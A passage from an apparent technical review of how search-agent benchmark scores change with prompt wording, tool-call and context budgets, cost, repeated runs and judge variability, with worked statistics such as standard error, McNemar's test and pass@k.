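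In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery on the I-GUIDE Platform*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a search assistant for geographic data that uses a ReAct-style loop of up to four steps. Rewording their test questions changed the ranking of the systems they compared, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked ahead of their own. One of the compared models wrote the new wordings, which could have helped it.

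No published test appears to paraphrase the questions or instructions of Natural Questions or BrowseComp-Plus for a search agent. The closest is Biased-NQ, a dataset from *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) made from all 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions. GPT-4o altered each question by building in a false assumption, adding a false belief held by the person asking, or appending an unrelated sentence. Only the unrelated sentence preserves the question's meaning, and it adds text instead of rewording the question. A drop in accuracy on the other two-thirds would measure how well a model resists misleading claims.

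A paraphrase test on Natural Questions would also need a good scoring rule. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2025 study by Hua and others, which found that much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from crude answer extraction. When a language model judged the answers, the rankings agreed across prompts again. Exact match is a similarly crude and strict rule, so a new wording could raise a model's score mainly by changing how it phrases its answers, as with the examples in InstructGPT's prompt.

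### The 2022 claim that ReAct is robust

Yao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ReAct's performance "is robust to prompt selections", meaning the choice of worked examples in the prompt. They cited their experiments on interactive tasks, such as a text-based game, not question answering. For HotpotQA and FEVER, they reported that adding more examples didn't help.

Even if that claim is true, it may not apply to agents in 2026. Every example in the 2022 prompts was a complete run in which a person had called the tools at the right moments, so a model that imitated the examples would search. Most current agents get only tool descriptions and instructions, with no examples, and must decide whether to search and how often. Seed-OSS-36B's 40-point gap and the variation in molecule scores both occurred in this newer setting. The 2022 result is therefore not a reason to assume that a search agent's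 score would stay about the same with a new prompt.

### Reporting several wordings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend that benchmark authors compare the same models under several wordings and report accuracy, the gaps between models and call frequency together. They also recommend running the supplied-report condition under the same wordings. If a model is stable when given the information but unstable with tools, its problem is obtaining the information. They want authors to report the calling format, the number of runs that hit a limit, and the numbers of rejected and repeated calls.

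Authors who report results on BrowseComp-Plus should include the number of searches per question, since an agent that searches once and one that searches 20 times can both have a call frequency of 100%. They should also say how many prompt wordings they used, because the typical spread in molecules nearly tripled when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski went from five wordings to ten.

The main obstacle is cost. At the 2025 prices that Chen and colleagues paid, running the full benchmark with five wordings would cost about $1,800 for GPT-5 and $9,200 for Claude Opus 4. Testing five wordings on a random 150 questions would take 750 runs, fewer than the 830 in one pass of the full benchmark. Each score would have a margin of error of up to eight points. But because every wording would use the same questions, the test should still detect an effect half as large as the one for Seed-OSS-36B.

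## Experiments that change the tool-call budget

Researchers can also raise or lower the tool-call budget, the maximum number of calls the harness allows per question, while keeping the model, prompt and search tool the same. This shows how much an agent gains from being allowed to search for longer. Often it gains little, because many agents stop long before they reach the limit.

### What an evaluator can limit

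An evaluator can cap tool calls, turns (model replies, each of which may contain several calls), tokens, context length or running time. Most harnesses use more than one cap, and a run ends when it reaches any of them.

The caps have grown since 2022, when Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 tool calls per question on 373 web-search questions, most of which ask for a whole table. Other limits are much looser: 128 turns in Liu and Zhu's tests, 1,000 steps for Step 3.5 Flash and ten million tokens for Claude Opus 5.

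The same turn limit allows some models more searches than others. In Liu and Zhu's tests, GLM 5.1 sent an average of 1.87 queries per search turn, while gpt-oss-120B sent one. At those rates, GLM 5.1 could run about 240 searches in 128 turns, and gpt-oss-120B could run 128.

Agents also differ in how much of the budget they use. On GISA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on averaged 12.2 calls out of a maximum of 30 and had the best exact-match score, 19.30%. GLM-4.7 averaged 28.0 calls and scored 14.21%. With an average that high, at least four in five of GLM-4.7's runs must have used more than 20 calls, so the cap probably cut many of them short. A higher cap might raise GLM-4.7's score but would probably do little for Claude's.

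### Runs that end without an answer

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run that reaches a limit before the agent has answered. Liu and Zhu count these incomplete runs as wrong. The first two columns below are their results on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. The third is the accuracy of the same runs with the incomplete ones excluded.

| Agent | Incomplete runs (%) | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Accuracy, finished runs (%) |
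|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 9.8 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.5 | 69.2 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.7 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.3 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 38.0 | 52.2 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.8 | 38.0 | 43.6 |

Tongyi DeepResearch moves from fifth place to first. The third column overstates its performance, since the questions it failed to finish were probably harder than the rest, and a person who asked one of them would have received no answer. But nearly all of its incomplete runs ended because the context window was full, which a different harness might have prevented. The same model scored 80.12% in CORE, which manages the context.

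A third option is to make the agent answer when it reaches the limit. This can help when the agent has found the answer but is still checking it. Liu and Zhu report that nearly four in ten of Tongyi DeepResearch's incomplete runs had already retrieved a gold document. But the agent may also guess from memory, so two papers could report different scores for runs that went equally well.

Zhuang and colleagues turned off forced answers and reported why each run stopped. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 60% with command-line search of the whole collection and 73% with BM25 and a document reader. The command-line agent ran out of time on 18 of the 100 questions, even though it had 90 minutes per question and the BM25 agent had 60. It answered 73% of the remaining 82 questions correctly, so the time limit could account for the entire gap between the two search tools.

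### Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10, 30 and 100 calls

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the effect of the tool-call budget. Its agent follows a ReAct loop on the live web with two tools, one that searches and one that reads a page, each with its own budget.

They define the goal as the highest accuracy within the budget. Let *bᵢ* be the budget for tool *i*, and let *cᵢ*(*x*; π) be the number of calls to that tool that agent π makes on question *x*. If ŷ(*x*) is the agent's answer and *y*(*x*) the correct one, the problem is

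maximise over π: Acc_b(π) = Eₓ[ 1{ŷ(*x*) = *y*(*x*)} ]

subject to *cᵢ*(*x*; π) ≤ *bᵢ* for every tool *i* and every question *x*.

The term in braces is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average Eₓ over the questions is the accuracy. The limit applies to each question separately, so an agent can't use calls left over from an easy question on a hard one.

Liu and colleagues chose to cap calls because calls determine how much outside information an agent can get, and because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Tokens still cost money, so they also calculate what each run cost:

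C(*x*; π) = c_token(*x*; π) + Σᵢ *cᵢ*(*x*; π) · *Pᵢ*

Here c_token is what the model provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, with a discount for text already processed in an earlier turn. *Pᵢ* is the price of one call to tool *i*, which the paper sets at a tenth of a cent for both tools.

The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp at three tool-call budgets. The last column is the cost per question divided by the accuracy. At a budget of 10, for example, 5.2 cents / 0.103 is about 50 cents.

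| Agent | Budget per tool | Accuracy (%) | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With a budget of 100 tool calls, the ReAct agent made an average of 15.6, about 14 of them searches. These calls cost about 1.6 cents of the 9.9-cent total, and tokens cost the rest.

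Raising the tool-call budget from 10 to 30 added nearly six searches per question, but the score rose by only 0.2 points. The score rose another 2.1 points between budgets of 30 and 100, though the agent made only half a search more per question, so the extra searches probably don't explain much of that gain. Some of it may be chance, since scores at the largest budget varied by about 1.2 points either way over three runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of the questions without tools, so about half of its correct answers may not depend on searching.

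Whether a larger budget can help depends on how many runs reach the smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the search limit in 9.24% of runs at a budget of 30, 0.79% at 50, and none at 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, searched about twice as much and hit the limit of 30 on 42.81% of questions. When Liu and colleagues raised Flash's budget to 100, that share fell to 2.60%, but accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

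Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to agents that stop early, either with an answer they treat as good enough or because they are stuck, and that get no signal that they have calls left. The search agent mostly wasn't running out of calls, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was in a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. With a cap of 50 calls, it used 46.0 on average and completed 36.8% of the tasks. With a cap of 70, it completed 63.0%.

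### Showing the agent what is left

The Budget Tracker is a short block of text that the harness adds after each tool result. It lists the number of searches and page reads used and remaining. The prompt also includes advice to run three to five varied queries at once and read two or three pages when at least 70% of the budget is left, and to run a single focused query when less than 30% is left.

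With the tracker and a budget of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8%, about the same as the plain agent with a budget of 100, and cost 31.3% less. It scored 2.5 points higher than the plain agent with a budget of 10 and read nearly twice as many pages. At a budget of 100, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, mostly by one to three points.

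The tracker gives the agent both a running count and advice on how to search, and Liu and colleagues don't test the advice without the count. It is therefore unclear how much of the tracker's gain comes from knowing the budget. Seed-OSS-36B gained 40 points from a longer prompt, which suggests that advice alone can matter a great deal.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that shows the agent its remaining tool calls and output tokens together. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a model with a running count of its searches, then removes the count and gives it only the total in plain language. The training prompt encourages the model to answer from its own knowledge where it can and to save searches for facts it doesn't know. This makes sense for a product that pays for its searches, but in a benchmark the score would depend more on what the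 model remembers.

### BATS and the price of using the whole budget

Liu and colleagues then built BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), a harness that keeps the agent working until the budget runs out. It has three main parts:

1. The agent sorts the question's clues into broad ones that can produce candidates and narrow ones that can only check a candidate. It keeps a checklist of steps, including the ones that failed, so that it doesn't repeat them.
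2. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against every clue. It then accepts the answer, continues on the same path or abandons the path, depending partly on how much budget is left. A summary replaces the full record of the attempt.
3. After an accepted answer, the agent starts a new attempt with whatever budget remains. At the end, a language model picks the best of the accepted answers.

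With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp score from 12.6% to 24.6%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 19.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 9.7% to 14.3%. These are 2025 models, and the leading models now reach about 90%.

Both agents had the same budget, but BATS spent about $1.10 per question, averaging 87.3 searches and 13.6 page reads, while the plain agent spent 9.9 cents. BATS cost about $4.50 per correct answer, compared with 79 cents for the plain agent. Each additional correct answer BATS gave over the plain agent cost about $8.

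For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the plain agent as many calls as BATS by running it several times and taking a majority vote. They did this on 200 of the questions, and BATS was more accurate at every budget. In other tests, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer scored 18.7%, so the further attempts added 5.9 points. That version scored 15.4% without the checking step and 14.6% without planning or checking.

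### Reasoning effort as a way to buy more searching

Raising a model's reasoning effort can also make it search more, as it did for gpt-oss-20B. Chen and colleagues tested both gpt-oss models at three levels of effort, using the same prompt and the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever each time.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Search calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | low | 13.37 | 17.37 | 1.87 |
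| gpt-oss-20B | medium | 29.88 | 41.31 | 13.64 |
| gpt-oss-20B | high | 34.58 | 49.29 | 23.87 |
| gpt-oss-120B | low | 24.94 | 22.50 | 2.21 |
| gpt-oss-120B | medium | 37.59 | 43.45 | 9.64 |
| gpt-oss-120B | high | 42.89 | 52.63 | 18.35 |

The smaller model gained about 1.4 points of accuracy for each extra search between low and medium effort, but only about 0.5 between medium and high.

Besides increasing the number of searches, higher reasoning effort may help a model write better queries, notice a useful document sooner or combine clues more reliably. This experiment can't separate those effects from the effect of extra searching, though the rise in evidence recall is good evidence that searching accounts for part of the gain. The larger model at medium effort also beat the smaller one at high effort with less than half as many searches.

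Turning on thinking doesn't always increase the number of tool calls. On GISA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer tool calls with thinking on than with it off (12.2 against 15.8), scored higher (19.30% against 16.36%), and cost less per question ($1.37 against $1.62).

### Why more calls need not cause more correct answers

In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten models, the agents that searched most tended to score highest. In Liu and Zhu's newer group of six agents, the pattern was nearly the reverse. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120B had the lowest with 33. Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of extra searches, because the agents differ in many other ways.

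Comparing a single agent's runs has a different problem. Hard questions make the agent both search longer and fail more often. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing questions about Korea, reports that most models made more searches on the questions they got wrong, but this doesn't show that searching makes agents worse. One model, A.X-4.0, searched less when it was wrong, probably because it gave up too early.

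A better test changes only the budget. When K-BrowseComp doubled the budget from 10 searches to 20, accuracy fell by 1.0% for Gemma-4-31B and rose by 4.0% for K-EXAONE-236B. This measures the effect of allowing more searches, so it understates the effect of doing more searches if the agent doesn't use the extra calls. Liu and colleagues tried to get the agent to use its budget by telling it, whenever it proposed an answer, that it still had budget left and should keep looking. This helped the plain agent at first, but its accuracy then levelled off.

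Liu and Zhu estimated the effect of a lower cap without rerunning the agents. They divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and the page reads that followed it. They assumed that a correct run would still be correct under a cap of *K* episodes if it had retrieved a gold document by episode *K*, or if it never retrieved one. The six agents would keep between 86.3% and 92.4% of their correct answers under a cap of 20, and between 97.0% and 99.8% under a cap of 40. These figures are upper limits, because an agent that has just found the right document may still need several more searches to recognise it.

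More searching may also change how agents fail. *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers failed runs from eight agents, whose median run length ranged from 5 to 75 tool calls. Among the agents that searched least, 29% to 33% of failures happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. Among those that searched most, the share was 16% to 19%, and more of their failures came from mishandling candidate answers or ignoring one of the question's conditions. This also compares different agents, so it has the same weakness, but it fits the diminishing returns in the gpt-oss results.

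### A sweep from 10 to 50 decisions

*Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, both using the model Qwen3.8-Flash, on 128 randomly chosen BrowseComp-Plus questions. One agent sends queries to a fixed search tool. The other, called PSA, writes a short program at each step that can search, filter, rerank and extract passages. PSA keeps the results in a workspace outside the context. The researchers ran both agents from scratch at limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 decisions, where one decision is one reply from the model.

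The query agent scored 39.06% with a limit of 10 decisions and never scored higher at larger limits, where its lowest score was 31.25%. Its final-step input grew from 31,700 to 141,600 tokens. PSA scored 35.16% with 10 decisions, but at limits of 30 and above it led by 12 to 13 points and used about 40% fewer tokens in the final step.

An evaluator who tested only at 10 decisions might have preferred the query agent, though its four-point lead is within the margin of error. The larger gaps at 30 to 50 decisions are outside the margin of error, but they come from one set of questions and one run per setting, so they don't account for how much an agent's score varies between runs.

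The way Qian and colleagues count decisions affects the result in two ways. Either agent can run several searches in one decision, and one of PSA's programs can chain operations that would take other agents several turns, so equal budgets don't mean equal amounts of searching. When an agent ran out of decisions, it got one more model call, without tools, to answer from the evidence gathered so far. That call didn't count towards the limit, which probably helps explain why the query agent did so well with 10 decisions. Qian and colleagues kept failed runs in the averages, including 27 of PSA's 640.

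The token counts also cover only the last step. Because the model processes its context again at every step, the total for a full run would be much larger, and the gap between the agents could be different.

### Limits on the context

A small context window can end a run even when plenty of tool calls remain. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B in a plain ReAct loop on BrowseComp-Plus with windows of 128,000 and 8,000 tokens. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the small window, at 11.8% against 13.6%. The model did poorly even with the large window, so the result is weak evidence about agents that run dozens of useful searches.

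The window mattered much more when Wu and colleagues combined 32 separate questions from sets such as Natural Questions into one task. They added up the questions' F1 scores, so a perfect total would be 32. The same model scored 1.41 with the large window and 0.37 with the small one. Both totals are poor, but the one with the small window is about three-quarters lower.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to manage a small context window. Before the harness loads a tool result, it shows the agent the result's size and the remaining context space. The agent then chooses whether to keep its full history or summarise part or all of it. During training, a run earned no reward if it exceeded the context limit, which fell in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored 14.7% on BrowseComp-Plus with an 8,000-token window, slightly above the much larger Qwen3-235B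 with a 128,000-token window.

The paper describes its method's performance as nearly unchanged when the window shrinks from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens. This holds for shorter tasks, such as 16 joined questions, where a 7-billion-parameter model's total F1 fell only from 4.11 to 3.80. On 32 questions, it fell by more than a third, from 3.25 to 2.06.

Wu and colleagues gave the same information about remaining space to Search-R1, which can't summarise its history, and the information made almost no difference. An agent probably benefits from knowing its limits only if it can act on them. The Budget Tracker's agent could at least change its queries and the number of pages it read.

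The results from Wu and colleagues also show why the share of runs with an answer is a poor substitute for accuracy. On the 32-question tasks, the earlier method MEM1 gave an answer 61.7% of the time, more often than their method, but its total F1 was lower. They think MEM1, which compresses its history at every step, loses information it needs later.

### Accuracy against cost

A score at a single tool-call budget doesn't show whether the agent stopped by itself or hit the limit, how much money it spent, or what it would have gained from more searching. Researchers can show most of this by running the agent at several budgets and plotting accuracy against the money it spent. If the curve is flat, the agent is either not using the extra budget or not gaining from it. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score understates what the agent can do.

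The same plot can compare different agents. The table uses costs from Zhuang and colleagues' tests of their folder design and competing designs on the same 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, folder with contents lists | 68 | $0.05 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, folder with contents lists | 78 | $0.28 | $0.36 |
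| GPT-5.4-mini, BM25 and document reader | 68 | $0.46 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, command line on whole collection | 78 | $1.10 | $1.41 |
| GPT-5.4, folder with contents lists | 82 | $1.25 | $1.52 |

Two of these agents are poor value. GPT-5.4-mini with BM25 got the same accuracy as GPT-5.4-nano with the folder at nine times the cost, and the command-line version matched the folder version at four times the cost. The other three form the Pareto frontier, meaning that for each of them, no other agent in the table is both cheaper and at least as accurate.

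Cost per correct answer is always lowest for the cheapest agent here, so the cost of each additional correct answer is more useful to someone who needs the extra accuracy. Moving from nano to mini with the folder design costs 23 cents more per question and gains ten points, or $2.30 for each extra correct answer. Moving from mini to the full GPT-5.4 costs 97 cents more and gains four points, or about $24 for each. GPT-5.4 ran out of turns on eight of the 100 questions, so a larger turn budget might have raised both its score and its cost.

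On GISA, Qwen3-Max scored 17.96% and cost $0.27 per question, or about $1.50 per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.30% and cost $1.37 per question, or about $7.10 per correct answer. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy puts Claude first, but by only five questions out of 373.

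## Repeated runs and chance

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen3-Max by five questions out of 373 on GISA, a gap that could disappear in another run. Chance affects a score through the questions in the benchmark, the path the agent takes, and the mark the judge gives a borderline answer. Researchers can measure the variation between runs by rerunning the agent, and the variation in judging by having the judge mark the same answers several times. Only adding questions reduces the variation that comes from the choice of questions, but a short formula gives its size.

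### Sampling error

Suppose an agent answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all questions of that kind, the standard error is the typical distance between this score and the agent's accuracy on all of them:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a benchmark score is about 1.7 points with 830 questions, 5 points with 100 and 7 points with 50. The usual margin of error is twice the standard error, because about 95% of scores fall within that distance of the true value.

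| Questions | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% margin (points) | Who used this number on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 1.7 | 3.4 | Chen and colleagues, for their main results |
| 150 | 4.1 | 8.0 | Sun and colleagues, for their prompt and harness tests |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.8 | Zhuang and colleagues, for their folder design |
| 57 | 6.6 | 13.0 | Vuong and colleagues, for the collection of 553 million documents |

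The error shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. At 90%, it is about one point on 830 questions.

The 13-point leaderboard gap between the two gpt-oss-120B entries is more than five standard errors, so their set-ups must have differed. The 1.3-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 is only about half a standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The standard error formula assumes a random sample of questions, which BrowseComp-Plus is not, so the standard error doesn't cover how results might differ on other kinds of questions. For a reader who cares only about these 830 questions, there is no sampling error, but scores can still vary by chance from run to run.

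### Testing two agents on the same questions

When two agents answer the same questions, many of the hard ones are hard for both. Treating the two scores as separate samples ignores this and can hide a real difference between the agents. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains how to use the test to compare two models.

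Let *b* be the number of questions that only agent A got right and *c* the number that only agent B got right. If the agents are equally good, the disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If two agents are equally good, McNemar's test gives a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. When the agents disagree on only a few questions, an exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a coin flip, is safer.

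In the invented example below, agent A scores 60% and agent B scores 50% on 100 questions. The columns show two ways this could happen.

| | Agents mostly solve the same questions | Agents often solve different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 46 | 30 |
| Only A right (*b*) | 14 | 30 |
| Only B right (*c*) | 4 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 36 | 20 |
| χ² | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Exact p-value | 0.03 | 0.20 |

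The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the agents were equally good. A ten-point lead is fairly good evidence in the left column and weak evidence in the right one. A test that treated the scores as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.15 in both cases.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) includes a real case like the one in the right column. Two methods disagreed on 40 examples, which split 25 to 15, and the exact p-value was 0.15.

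For the command-line and retriever agents that Li and colleagues compared on BrowseComp-Plus, *b* is 176 and *c* is 76, so χ² is 100² / 252, or about 40, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But when two agents disagree on 252 questions, one must lead by about 31 questions, or nearly four points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With a single run of each agent on all 830 questions, a real difference of two or three points would usually not be significant.

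### How much one run differs from the next

The largest experiment on run-to-run variation used coding tasks, not search. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0, it should always pick the likeliest.)

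The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and harness. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for example, averaged 23.9%, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a paper that reported one run could have shown either number.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the servers that run a model vary slightly in how they round numbers and group requests. It also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same harness.

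Small differences between runs grow because each step depends on everything before it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then looked in a single file and the second in a whole folder, and only the second fixed the bug. Two runs of a search agent could diverge in the same way at the first query, though Bjarnason and colleagues did not test search agents.

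Chance can also determine whether a run finishes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as classifying DNA sequences, with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. They ran every configuration five times, and in 42% of them some runs finished while others did not. The shares of incomplete runs reported on BrowseComp-Plus, such as Tongyi DeepResearch's 38.0%, would probably also vary somewhat if the benchmark were repeated.

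Agents that search the live web can also vary between runs because search results change. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that 100 queries sent to Google twice, about a week apart, returned noticeably different results.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are fixed, *QRAE* (2026) compares two ways of handling the context over five runs each. One averaged 13.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the other averaged 17.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3. These scores varied much less than the coding agents' scores, but these agents spent under 30 seconds on an average question and got most questions wrong. I expect the score of a strong agent that searches for many minutes to vary more, because it has more chances to search differently from one run to the next.

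### Any-run and every-run accuracy

An agent can get a similar score on every run while solving different questions each time. Researchers can check for this by running every question several times and calculating two measures. Any-run accuracy is the share of questions that the agent solves in at least one run, and every-run accuracy is the share that it solves in all of them.

In the invented example below, two agents answer the same ten questions four times each. Agent A solves the same six questions in every run and never solves the other four. Agent B solves three questions in every run, solves another six in two of the four runs, and never solves the last one.

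| | Average accuracy | Any-run accuracy | Every-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 90% | 30% |

A person who asks a question once is equally likely to get a right answer from either agent. Asking again doesn't help with agent A, but it often helps with agent B, provided the person can recognise the right answer among several. For a task that must work every time, agent A is better because its failures are predictable.

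Any-run accuracy can only rise as the number of runs grows, and every-run accuracy can only fall, so both need the number of runs beside them. Bjarnason and colleagues use a version that allows comparisons between studies with different numbers of runs. If an agent solved question *i* in *cᵢ* of *m* runs, they estimate the chance of success over *k* runs as follows:

pass@*k* = average over questions of 1 − C(*m* − *cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

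pass^*k* = average over questions of C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. The first formula estimates the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the second the chance that all of them do. For a question solved in six of ten runs, these estimates are 87% and 33% for two runs, and 100% and 2% for five runs.

In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. Devstral 2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% and had a narrower range, solving 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time.

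### A documentation assistant run ten times

Gupta, Bhatia and Li ran the same kind of test on a search agent in real use (*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, 2026). The agent answers questions about software products by searching their documentation, and it decides what to search for and how often. They asked it 739 questions ten times each and checked whether its searches returned the page that answers the question.

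The agent found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions (any-run accuracy) and in every run for 50.9% (every-run accuracy). On the 18.5% of questions where it found the page in some runs but not others, it succeeded in about 57% of runs. These figures measure retrieval, not whether the agent answered correctly.

A simpler system that searched once and then answered found the right page 61.8% of the time, so letting the agent plan its searches did not help it find the page. According to a GPT-4o judge, the agent's answers were much more complete (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of their claims (82.9% against 95.7%). The share of correct claims was also slightly lower (80.9% against 82.8%). Gupta and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, so the two-point gap in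 correctness is weak evidence, though the larger gaps in completeness and support are harder to dismiss.

They also looked for the step at which runs diverged. When they compared every pair of the ten answers to a question, about a quarter of the pairs differed in meaning. In 43.9% of those, the runs first diverged in how they searched. The most common single cause was a different number of queries in the first round. For example, when asked about usage reporting in one product, the agent sent four queries in one run and three in another.

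Another 18.0% of the differing pairs followed the same steps and diverged only in the final text. In 185 of these, the two answers contradicted each other. For example, the agent wrote in one run that production sandboxes can't be reset, and in another that they can, with caution. A score based only on retrieval would be the same for both runs.

The study covers one company's system, and the percentage for each cause depends on thresholds the researchers chose. These percentages may not apply to BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent needs several documents per question and has many more chances to diverge.

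### How much the judge varies

A language model judge can mark the same answer differently from one time to the next. *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares that variation with the variation between an agent's own runs. It tests three agents that follow a ReAct loop on the live web and can search for images as well as text. Each agent ran five times on each of four benchmarks. The judge, GPT-4o, then marked the answers from one run of each agent five times.

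The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, for their own agent, ModalSearcher-8B.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy (%) | Five runs of the agent | Five markings of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-VL | 48.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| MMSearch | 70.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| ModalSearch-Bench | 45.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| VisBrowse | 33.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The judge varied less than the agent in all 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. Rerunning the agent is therefore usually a better use of money than regrading its answers. Some of the variation between runs probably came from the search engine, so runs might vary less with a fixed set of documents.

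Repeated marking can even make a score look more certain than it is. Another agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 13.5% over its five runs on ModalSearch-Bench. The judge marked one of those runs five times, and that run averaged 16.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.05% to 16.75%. A researcher with only that run would have reported a precise score nearly three points above the agent's average.

The experiment measures whether the judge gives consistent verdicts, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. It also used only one judge, so it doesn't measure differences between judges. Switching judges changed GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.6 points.

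### An agent can be consistently wrong

Repeated runs show how much a score depends on luck, but not whether the agent is right. Agreement between runs can be a useful sign of confidence, but an agent that misreads a clue the same way every time will give the same wrong answer in every run. In Gupta and colleagues' test, there were about 226 questions for which the agent didn't find the right page in any of ten runs. Repetition alone can't explain why, since the agent may have searched badly or the page may have been hard to retrieve.

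Faults in a benchmark also affect every run. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct agent is marked wrong each time, and an agent that learned an answer in training will recall it each time. A poor prompt can likewise lower the score in every run. Seed-OSS-36B would probably have scored about 8% again if Sun and colleagues had rerun it with the default prompt.

More runs don't make up for a small set of questions either. Let *pᵢ* be the agent's chance of solving question *i*, and let *p* be the average of these chances. The sampling error of a single run splits into two parts:

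*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* = Var(*pᵢ*) / *n* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *n*

The term with Var(*pᵢ*) comes from the choice of questions, since some are easier than others. The last term comes from random variation between runs on the same question, and it is the only one that repeated runs reduce.

Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points on 500 tasks, allows a rough estimate of the standard error. If a search agent at 50% accuracy varied as much per question, one run on 100 questions would have a standard error of 5.0 points. Five runs on the same 100 questions would reduce it to 4.0, and more runs could not reduce it below 3.7. One run on 500 different questions costs about the same as those five runs and would have a standard error of 2.2, so to estimate an agent's general accuracy, it is better to spend money on new questions before repeated runs.

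### How many runs to detect two or three points

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on a fixed set of questions. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs each agent needs is about

runs = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The two constants set a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes 36 runs to detect a one-point difference and 9 to detect a two-point difference. The same formula gives 4 runs for three points.

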